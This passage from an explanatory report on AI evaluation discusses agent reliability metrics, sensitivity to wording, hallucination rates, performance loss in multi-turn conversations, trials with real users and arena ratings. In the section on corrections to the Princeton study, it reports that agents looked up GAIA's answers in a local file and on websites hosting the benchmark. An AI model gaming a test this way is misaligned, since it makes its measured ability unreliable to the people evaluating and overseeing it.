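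Real models fall between agents A and B. If Kimi had the same chance of success on every question, a pass@3 of 75% would imply a 37% chance per attempt, and it would solve only 5% of the questions all three times. It actually solves 45% all three times, which shows that it is dependable on many questions and erratic on others.

Some measures can hide a real gain in reliability. If a developer turned agent B into agent A, users could depend on it for most tasks, and pass^8 would rise from 17% to 80%. But the average would stay at 80%, and pass@8 would fall from nearly 100% to 80%, which would look like a decline. A 50% time horizon can also hide such gains. If an agent still fails half its two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon stays at two hours even if its success on ten-minute tasks rises from 80% to 99%, although its 80% horizon would rise.

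Average success can also rise while reliability falls. Suppose an old agent always solved the same 60% of tasks, and its developer replaces it with agent B. Average success rises from 60% to 80%, but the share of tasks solved in all eight attempts falls from 60% to 17%.

### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested whether reliability has kept pace with average success, using agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models range from spring 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo) to spring 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

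The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA tests general assistants, which may need to browse the web, read files and run code to find a short factual answer. The researchers ran only its validation set of 165 questions. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from tau-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, and excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

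They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | How similar the kinds of action are from run to run |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
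| | Resources | How little the cost and time vary from run to run |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and field names, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
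| | Discrimination | The chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rules |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

For outcome consistency, they ran each task five times and calculated

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks,

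where p is now the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task counts as 1 if the agent solves it in every run or in none, 0.36 if it solves it in four runs or one, and 0.04 if it solves it in three or two. Agent A would score 1. With many runs per task, agent B would score 0.36.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as chance, because its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it completed from the ones it failed.

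The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier metric. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time would still get a high score.

Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scored 0.72 for consistency, and the most accurate scored 0.77.

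Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, but discrimination did not improve as much and mostly got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker has a discrimination of only 0.54, so its stated confidence barely separates its successes from its failures.

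### Corrections to the study

*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first draft of their paper, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% for 14 models. Readers then pointed out a mistake in the formula. It gave zero to every task whose five runs did not all end the same way, so a task that an agent solved four times out of five counted the same as one it solved twice. The final version of the paper, which uses the corrected formula and a partly different set of models, reports 55% to 87%.

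The researchers also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file in their own working directory and on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. For the final version, they blocked access to both and fixed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task involving a particular type of spreadsheet. Faults like these affect consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent will succeed every time if it looks up the answer and fail every time if its tool is broken.

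Faulty answer keys also distort measurements of predictability. The researchers found that agents appeared better calibrated on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set. An agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

After the corrections, Princeton's main finding is still that the newest models were much more accurate than their predecessors but that their reliability improved far less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

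### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. Across the 15 agents, overall reliability varies by 0.18 and accuracy by 0.63, so the spread in reliability is 28% as large. But Rabanser and colleagues expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. That implies a logarithmic scale, on which shrinking the shortfall from a perfect score by the same factor always counts as the same progress. From the lowest score to the highest, the shortfall shrinks by a factor of 2.4 for reliability and 4.2 for accuracy. The spread in reliability is then about 61% as large as the spread in accuracy, so reliability still lags, but by much less than on the raw scale.

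Scores on some of the metrics also had little room to improve. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.92 for robustness, including the least accurate one. The test of tool failures was probably too mild. According to the study's pseudocode, the testing software interrupts 20% of tool calls but then retries each one up to three times. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, in that order, so an error reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls. A harder test might have revealed differences between old and new models.

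A more basic objection concerns the attempt to separate reliability from accuracy. An agent that fails the same tasks every time is perfectly consistent, but nobody would call it dependable in the ordinary sense. For any set of tasks, the corrected formula implies that

chance of succeeding twice in a row = accuracy − (1 − outcome consistency) / 4.

The least accurate agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80, which gives it about a 12% chance of completing the same task correctly twice. The most accurate agent has an accuracy of 80.0% and a consistency of 0.85, so its chance is about 76%. Their consistency scores are similar because repeated failure, which is the less accurate agent's usual result, counts as consistent too. A user who needs a task done correctly both times is therefore much more likely to get that from the more accurate agent, despite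 the similar consistency scores.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate accuracy, which measures how often an agent fails, from reliability, which describes how it fails. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before the way an agent fails stopped mattering. They consider moderate reliability acceptable for tools such as coding assistants when a person reviews the output.

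The measure of reliability is also not fully separate from accuracy. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier metric equals its accuracy, so a more accurate model scores higher for predictability even if it is no better at recognising its failures. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked agents. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore only reflect higher accuracy, which strengthens the study's conclusion that other kinds of reliability improved slowly.

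An outside reviewer on the platform PREreview raised further objections. Equal weights may not suit every use, since a bank would care far more about rule-breaking than about variable running costs. Related metrics might count the same property twice. The agents report their own confidence, and another language model scores their safety. The choice of metrics was also partly subjective, although the researchers fixed the list before running the experiments, so they could not pick metrics because they showed slow progress.

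The evidence comes from two benchmarks, each run with a single harness, and includes only 26 tasks from one of them. The newest models tested are from May 2026, before GPT-6, Gemini 4 and the Claude Fable models. VIALS-AA shows that consistency still differs greatly between newer models, but it cannot show whether consistency has improved over the years because it compares current models with one another.

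### Sensitivity to wording

Most benchmarks use one fixed wording for each task, so they do not measure whether a new model copes better with the varied ways people phrase a request. They also do not detect the weakness of a model that developers have tuned to the usual wording.

Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Models differed more in how well they handled these rewrites than in how well they handled tool failures or altered data formats. On the tracker, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their normal accuracy.

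Differences of that size can change a ranking. The agent with the highest overall reliability has 74.6% accuracy and keeps 84% of it after rewording, which leaves about 63%. Another agent starts at 71.1% and keeps 95%, which leaves about 68%. These are rough estimates because the tracker combines two benchmarks, but they show how testing with only one wording could rank the wrong agent first.

The effect depended on the kind of task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tau-bench's airline tasks allow only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question may start the wrong web search and build on its mistake.

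Part of the measured loss may come from rewordings that changed the information in the questions. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but they describe only automatic checks for formatting and length. One of their examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A casual rewording names both France and Paris, which makes the question easier. Another rewording could drop a detail and make a question impossible to answer.

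The scoring also adds a small bias, because the metric caps an agent's score at 1 even if it does better on the reworded tasks. An agent that is completely insensitive to wording would sometimes do slightly better or worse on them by chance, but only the worse results would affect its score.

The results are still stronger evidence of sensitivity than the GPQA-Diamond comparison described earlier, and they cover 15 models and longer tasks. In that comparison, different prompts and randomness settings changed one model's score by an amount that chance could explain. Artificial Analysis now also tests whether a model's decision stays the same when the tester moves or rewords the options.

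### Guessing instead of declining

A model that does not know an answer can say so or guess. Tests that report only accuracy count an admission of ignorance the same as a wrong answer, so guessing raises the score because guesses are occasionally right. A new model that has learned to decline when it does not know would be more reliable, but its accuracy would stay the same or even fall.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that separates the two. It had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports accuracy and two further figures:

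hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined),

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong.

The hallucination rate is the fraction of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it does not answer correctly. It is an imperfect measure of guessing, though often described as one, because some wrong answers may repeat errors in the training data, and the rate excludes lucky guesses, which count as correct.

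In autumn 2026, leading models differed widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the latter at medium effort, both had rates of 4%.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, so an accuracy test would score both at 70%. If one has a hallucination rate of 59%, it would give about 18 wrong answers and leave the other 12 questions unanswered or partly answered, while a model with a rate of 4% would give about one wrong answer.

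The most accurate models did not have the lowest hallucination rates. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in accuracy, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. Those figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, since the third-lowest, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

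The net score reflects both knowledge and declining to answer when unsure, but it weights the harm of a wrong answer the same as the benefit of a right one. Guessing is then worthwhile whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might in medicine, guessing is worthwhile only above 90%. A user who can easily check the answer may prefer a model that always offers its best guess. The best model therefore depends on how much harm errors do in a given use, so no single score can identify it for every use.

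Changes to the test can also make models appear to get worse. Version 1.1 removed questions that most models could answer, so most models scored lower on it than on the original. Leaks seem to have had little effect, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours, the company changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, which raised the implied reduction from 66% to 79%. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance.

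Overall rankings reflect a gain in restraint only if they give restraint some weight. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high score on the firm's Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. In the latest version of the index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the index is a simple weighted average, a model that cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4% would gain just under 3 points. An index based on accuracy alone would miss this gain, which is larger than the 2 points by which GPT-6.2 Sol improved on its predecessor.

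## The same task in one message and in a conversation

Most of the tests described so far give the model its whole task in one message. Real users often begin with a vague request and add details over several messages, as they think of them or see that the model has misunderstood. These tests could therefore miss a large improvement in handling such conversations, or show a gain that might disappear in them.

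### Cutting an instruction into pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two settings using the same tasks. In one task, a school mathematics problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. That is 8 melted each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60.

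The researchers split the problem into five pieces, called shards. The conversation opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages mention the sister, the rate of 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers before the melting comes up will probably say three hours, and it then has to abandon that answer.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece of the task per message, chose the piece that best fit the conversation and reworded it to sound natural. The researchers did not tell the model under test that more details would follow. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. Models could therefore make several attempts in a conversation, but only one when they received the whole task at once.

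Laban and colleagues compared five ways of presenting the same information:

| Condition | What the model receives | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | How well the model does normally |
| Concatenated | All the pieces in one message, as a list | Whether cutting and rewording the task made it harder |
| Sharded | One piece per message | Whether spreading the task over a conversation made it harder |
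| Recap | The sharded conversation, then a message restating every piece | Whether the model recovers once all the details are in one place |
| Snowball | One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | Whether constant reminders prevent the loss |

If a model does well in the full and concatenated conditions but badly in the sharded one, lost information and awkward rewording cannot be the main reason. If a recap does not restore its score, scattered details are not the whole problem, and something in the earlier conversation must still be lowering the score. If the snowball condition does not restore the score, forgetting the user's earlier messages does not fully explain the drop.

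### A large loss in all 15 models

The main experiment tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about twenty documents. With 600 instructions and ten runs per condition, the researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

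Every model did worse on every kind of task when the instruction came in pieces. Scores in the concatenated condition averaged 95% of those in the full condition, so rewording explained little of the loss. The paper's introduction gives an average fall of 25 points, from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of about 28%, while its abstract gives a relative loss of 39%. The model-by-model results support the abstract's figure. On the four kinds of task with right-or-wrong marking, scores average about 84% in the full condition and 49% in the sharded one, a relative loss of about 42%.

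Stronger models lost about as much of their score in conversation as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 36% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 38%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, perhaps because their replies were longer and contained more assumptions. On the tool-calling tasks, Gemini scored higher than Llama when the whole task came in one message (97.8% to 82.9%) but lower in conversation (36.3% to 45.5%).

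### Aptitude and unreliability

To see how performance had changed, Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each task to calculate two measures:

aptitude = the 90th percentile of the model's scores,

unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile.

Aptitude is roughly the model's score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its scores on good and bad runs. Moving from a single message to a conversation lowered aptitude by an average of 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. In conversation, good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points.

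Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly kept their ability but applied it much less consistently. Their definitions of aptitude and unreliability exaggerate this contrast when answers are marked simply right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when given the whole task at once, but in only five of ten when given it in pieces. Its average score falls from 100 to 50 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100. Aptitude, like pass@k, can be perfect even when the model succeeds only some of the time. A user who has one conversation about a problem would be affected by the fall in the average.

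### Why the models did not recover

Models often proposed a complete answer too early, guessed the missing details and then kept those guesses even after the user supplied the real ones. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between.

The recap and snowball conditions helped only partly. Laban and colleagues tried them with two models on the four kinds of task with right-or-wrong marking:

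| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| Concatenated | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| Sharded | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| Recap | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| Snowball | 65.3% | 61.8% |

In the recap condition, the last message to GPT-4o contained every detail, yet the model scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The earlier exchange was evidently still misleading it. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one with all the requirements in the first message.

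Reducing randomness by setting GPT-4o to choose its most probable next token almost every time cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the whole task came in one message. In conversation, unreliability stayed at about 30 points even with this setting applied to both the model and the simulated user. Tiny differences between runs remain at that setting, and a different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

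The loss also depends on the task. When the simulated user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. New sentences don't change the correct translation of earlier ones, so the model doesn't have to revise what it has already translated. But in the snowball problem, the detail about melting changes the whole answer.

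People may rarely reveal a request in such tiny pieces, so Laban and colleagues recut 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both models they tested became unreliable with only two. They argue that their results probably understate the difficulty of real conversations, since the simulated user never gives up and always supplies everything the model needs by the end. But a real user might notice and correct a model's wrong assumption, which the simulated user was not designed to do.

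### Newer models and changes of mind

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, ran 414 of these tasks on eight models, including several released in 2026. The average score was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came in pieces. For three of the newer models, the scores in one message and in conversation were:

| Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
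|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96% → 93% | 98% → 95% | 97% → 88% |
| Mathematics | 95% → 77% | 98% → 56% | 95% → 65% |
| Database queries | 94% → 43% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 42% |
| Tool calls | 87% → 41% | 94% → 38% | 95% → 51% |

A single-turn test would have missed the progress on the coding tasks. In the study by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 96.6% on the Python tasks when each came in one message, about the same as GPT-5.6 Luna's 96%. In conversation, GPT-4.1 scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93%. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different simulated users and scoring. Chen and colleagues marked only the last reply, which is usually stricter than stopping at the first correct answer, so scoring is unlikely to explain the gain. Memorisation might explain some of it, because the tasks came from two public benchmarks, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and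 a model that recognised a problem from its first piece could fill in the rest.

The other three kinds of task show no comparable improvement. On the database tasks, five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% in conversation, although their abilities differed widely. That suggests a shared obstacle in the test, such as the required form of the last reply. The obstacle could be overcome, because extra training raised one of those models to 64%.

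Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user considers a change. In one problem, a chef buys four bags of onions for $300. The user suggests two bags instead, which would cost $150, and then either accepts or rejects the idea. Average scores fell to 49.9% after an accepted change and 47.4% after a rejected one. Even when the user only asked two questions about the number of bags, without suggesting a change, the average fell to 51.0%.

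Models often treated a rejected suggestion as if the user had accepted it. In one problem, Jairus earns 80 cents a task and Jenny earns 50 cents, and the model had to calculate how much more Jairus earns for 20 tasks. The user suggested raising Jairus's rate to 90 cents and then rejected the change. GPT-5.6 Luna used 90 cents anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. Models also made this mistake, though less often, when the suggestion and its rejection came in a single message, so a single-turn benchmark could test for some of it.

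### Old and new models on the same test

A fairer way to measure progress is to give old and new models the same test. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models and all six kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss when a task moved from one message to a conversation was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

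GPT-5.6 Luna therefore lost about 29% less than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. But DeepSeek V3.2, which is also newer than GPT-4o, lost more. Grok 4.5 had the highest score when given the whole task at once, but not the smallest loss. The researchers limited replies to 1,000 tokens, which may have held back models that benefit from long reasoning.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause its failures in conversation, as in the self-conditioning experiments described earlier. They replayed 2,973 conversations with the user's messages unchanged, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by only 0.027, but there were large effects in both directions. On tasks marked right or wrong, 51% of the failed conversations now succeeded and 15% of the successful ones now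 failed. Replacing old replies does not help on every kind of task. Tool-calling scores rose sharply, but coding scores fell, probably because a model can build on its own earlier code.

### When the model can look things up

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models with seven search methods on 750 questions that required combining several facts. They simulated 1.5 million conversations and scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one.

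The loss was smaller than in the earlier studies. Scores fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7%, when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. With the full history, aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, but unreliability rose by 47%.

Averaged over the seven search methods, scores fell 5.8 points when the question was reworded as a list of clues in one message (the concatenated condition), then rose 0.6 points when the clues were spread over several messages. On average, then, the whole loss came from the rewording. Search methods that matched the question's text directly lost the most, because they found different documents for the conversational version. Repeated searches during a conversation later recovered some of the missing documents. But conversation also did harm of its own, since answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower even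 when the search had found every necessary document in both conditions.

Single-turn scores again did not predict how much each model's score would drop in conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both settings but lost 5.4 points in conversation, while Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma when the question came in one message, but the two scored almost the same in conversation.

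### Training that narrows the gap

Some of the weakness comes from habits that developers can train away. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait or ask for missing details instead of guessing. They then ran two copies of each model on the same problem, one with all the details in a single message and the other with the details spread over a conversation, and trained the second copy to match the first copy's answers. The method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

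On mathematics problems, the trained models' scores in conversation reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7% in conversation, but only from 72.5% to 73.8% on the original, complete problems. A developer who ran only the standard test would have seen a gain of about one point and missed the 27-point gain in conversation. The smallest model also improved in conversation, but its score fell by 7.6 points when it received all the pieces in one message.

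With a little extra training, the models also improved at database queries and tool calls. But both training and testing used the same kind of task, split into pieces, and a cooperative simulated user. The researchers made only a preliminary check with users who gave false details and later corrected them, in which one trained model did well. A high score could still partly reflect practice with this test.

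Models have therefore become better at handling tasks spread over a conversation, an improvement that single-turn tests don't detect. It is clearest in coding and in these specially trained small models, but large losses remain on most other tasks. None of these studies tested a model from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable families, so they may understate how much the leading models have improved.

### What real people got from the models

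Simulated users make large experiments affordable, but they can't show how much a better model helps a person. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave people questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and had them chat with a model before choosing an answer. The dataset covers 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and contains 7,336 conversations. Because the questions have known answers, the researchers could check whether people were right, which a preference vote would not show.

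Participants in the main study used either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. Half tried each question alone before using the model, and the others went straight to it. When the researchers tested the models alone and let them answer freely, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. Its lead was only 9 points among participants who went straight to the model and 5 among those who tried the question first. Upgrading from Llama to GPT-4o would have made a modest difference to these users, despite the large gap on the benchmark.

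People narrowed the gap between the two models by catching some of Llama's mistakes and by drawing worse answers from GPT-4o than it gave when tested alone. Chang and colleagues examined conversations that left the person with a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always answered correctly alone. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Often the person had asked a related but different question or left out an essential detail.

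In only 34% of conversations did the person enter the question almost word for word and accept the model's answer, as a benchmark assumes. The models still helped people who had first tried a question alone. After the conversation, 54% of their wrong answers became right and only 10% of their right answers became wrong.

The format of the model-only test also mattered. When a model had to reply with a single letter, as in many MMLU tests, its accuracy differed from that of its human users by an average of 21 points. Letting it answer freely, still without a user, reduced the average difference to 10 points.

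### The Oxford medical trial

The gap was wider in a medical trial led from the University of Oxford and reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The participants, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, read descriptions of medical situations, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

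The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most controls searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten situations, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the situations directly to the models, and later had a language model play the patient.

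| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Higher than people using a model | About the same as people using a model |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, people using a model did no better than the control group. But they did significantly worse at naming relevant conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. If 34% of the people using a model succeeded, about 48% of the control group would have succeeded at that odds ratio.

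Differences between the models also shrank when people used them. Alone, GPT-4o chose the right action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%. With people, the overall success rate was 43%, and none of the three models produced results significantly different from the control group's. Someone choosing a model by its solo score would have expected a 16-point advantage that users did not get.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full description. People had often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

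People lost much of what remained when they wrote their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants had to decide which to believe. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions and were only slightly better than the models at picking correct ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

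Participants were only pretending to be ill, so the trial can't show exactly how patients would behave. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to describe them well. Because participants were assigned at random, the trial is still strong evidence that these models did not help people with these cases, regardless of the models' medical knowledge.

### Why simulated users did not predict real ones

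The simulated patients in the Oxford trial consulted the same models as the real participants and did much better. Their results also poorly predicted which situations people would find difficult. The two groups' success rates were only weakly related for choosing an action and unrelated for naming conditions. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and situation, the simulated patients chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none, while real people's choices varied much more.

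One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient has the full description and can restate it fluently. It also phrases many things the same way as the model it consults. Real people forget symptoms, ask narrow questions such as whether stress could be the cause, and sometimes ignore good advice. One participant withheld information to test the model.

Chang and colleagues found a similar problem when they used GPT-4o to simulate their participants. The simulated users made too few human mistakes, so their results overestimated how well people would do. Across questions, the correlation between the success rates of simulated and real users was about 0.4. Testing the model alone, with free-text answers, looked less realistic but predicted real users' success better, with correlations of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama.

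Training the simulator on real conversations about 237 of the questions raised its correlation with real users on the other questions to about 0.64. Such a simulator could make testing with conversations cheaper, but researchers would need to check it against people again whenever the task or the kind of user changed.

The cut-up tasks avoid some of these problems because they measure only what happens when complete information arrives gradually, so the simulated user just has to deliver it. They can't measure whether a model detects that a person has left out a symptom, or whether the person understands the reply. A model that learned to ask better questions might help real patients a great deal but score no higher on a medical exam that supplies every symptom at the start.

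Neither ChatBench nor the Oxford trial can show whether models have improved in this respect, because all the models they tested date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. Finding out would require giving the same cases to two comparable groups of people, one using an old model and the other a new one.

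## Votes on chat answers and everyday questions

Many everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast or advice about a difficult colleague, have no single right answer, but the person asking can usually say which of two replies is better. Websites called arenas collect these preferences as votes. The best-known, Chatbot Arena, opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the site as the de facto standard for comparing models.

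### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor one rating and assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often one beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / [ 1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400) ],

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes:

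| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The arena's software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. It counts a tie as one win and one loss, and counts a decisive vote twice (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*). Only the gaps between ratings matter, so the operators fix an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and rate the others relative to it.

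These ratings are a form of log-odds, with each 100 points adding 0.58 to the log-odds of beating another model in a vote. They don't measure how well a model does the task, so two models can have equal ratings whether both answer well or both answer badly.

The method can also compare models that voters never compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, it places A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C. A chain of such comparisons can link this year's models to those of several years ago, but it becomes less reliable if the prompts change over that time. Singh and colleagues found that the site had stopped or nearly stopped showing voters 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating reflects the prompts that people sent while it was active. If visitors now send harder prompts,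 the rating may overstate how well the old model would do today.

### Why gains on hard prompts barely show

When two models both answer an easy question correctly and clearly, voters have little to go on except style. Suppose 90% of an arena's prompts are easy in this sense and 10% are hard. A new model writes in the same style as its predecessor, so it wins half the votes on easy prompts, but it wins 90% on hard ones. Its overall share is

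0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%,

which is a lead of only 28 points. On the hard prompts alone, the lead would be 382 points. A small change in style can have as much effect on the overall rating as this large gain in ability:

| New model compared with the old one | Easy prompts won | Hard prompts won | All prompts won | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better on hard prompts, same style | 50% | 90% | 54% | +28 |
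| Unbeatable on hard prompts, same style | 50% | 100% | 55% | +35 |
| Much better on hard prompts, less popular style | 45% | 90% | 49.5% | −3 |
| No better on hard prompts, more popular style | 55% | 50% | 54.5% | +31 |

An arena has no maximum score, so it doesn't saturate the way an exam does. But with this mix of prompts and no change in style, the new model could not lead the old one by more than 35 points, however much it improved.

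Voters may also fail to recognise the better answer to a hard question. If half of them can't tell and pick at random, the new model's share of votes on hard prompts falls from 90% to 70%, and its overall lead shrinks from 28 points to 14. Rating models separately on hard prompts solves dilution but doesn't help voters recognise the better answer.

### Style and length

An arena can try to remove the effect of style by adding it to the formula. For length, the corrected version is

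log-odds that A wins = ability gap + c × length gap,

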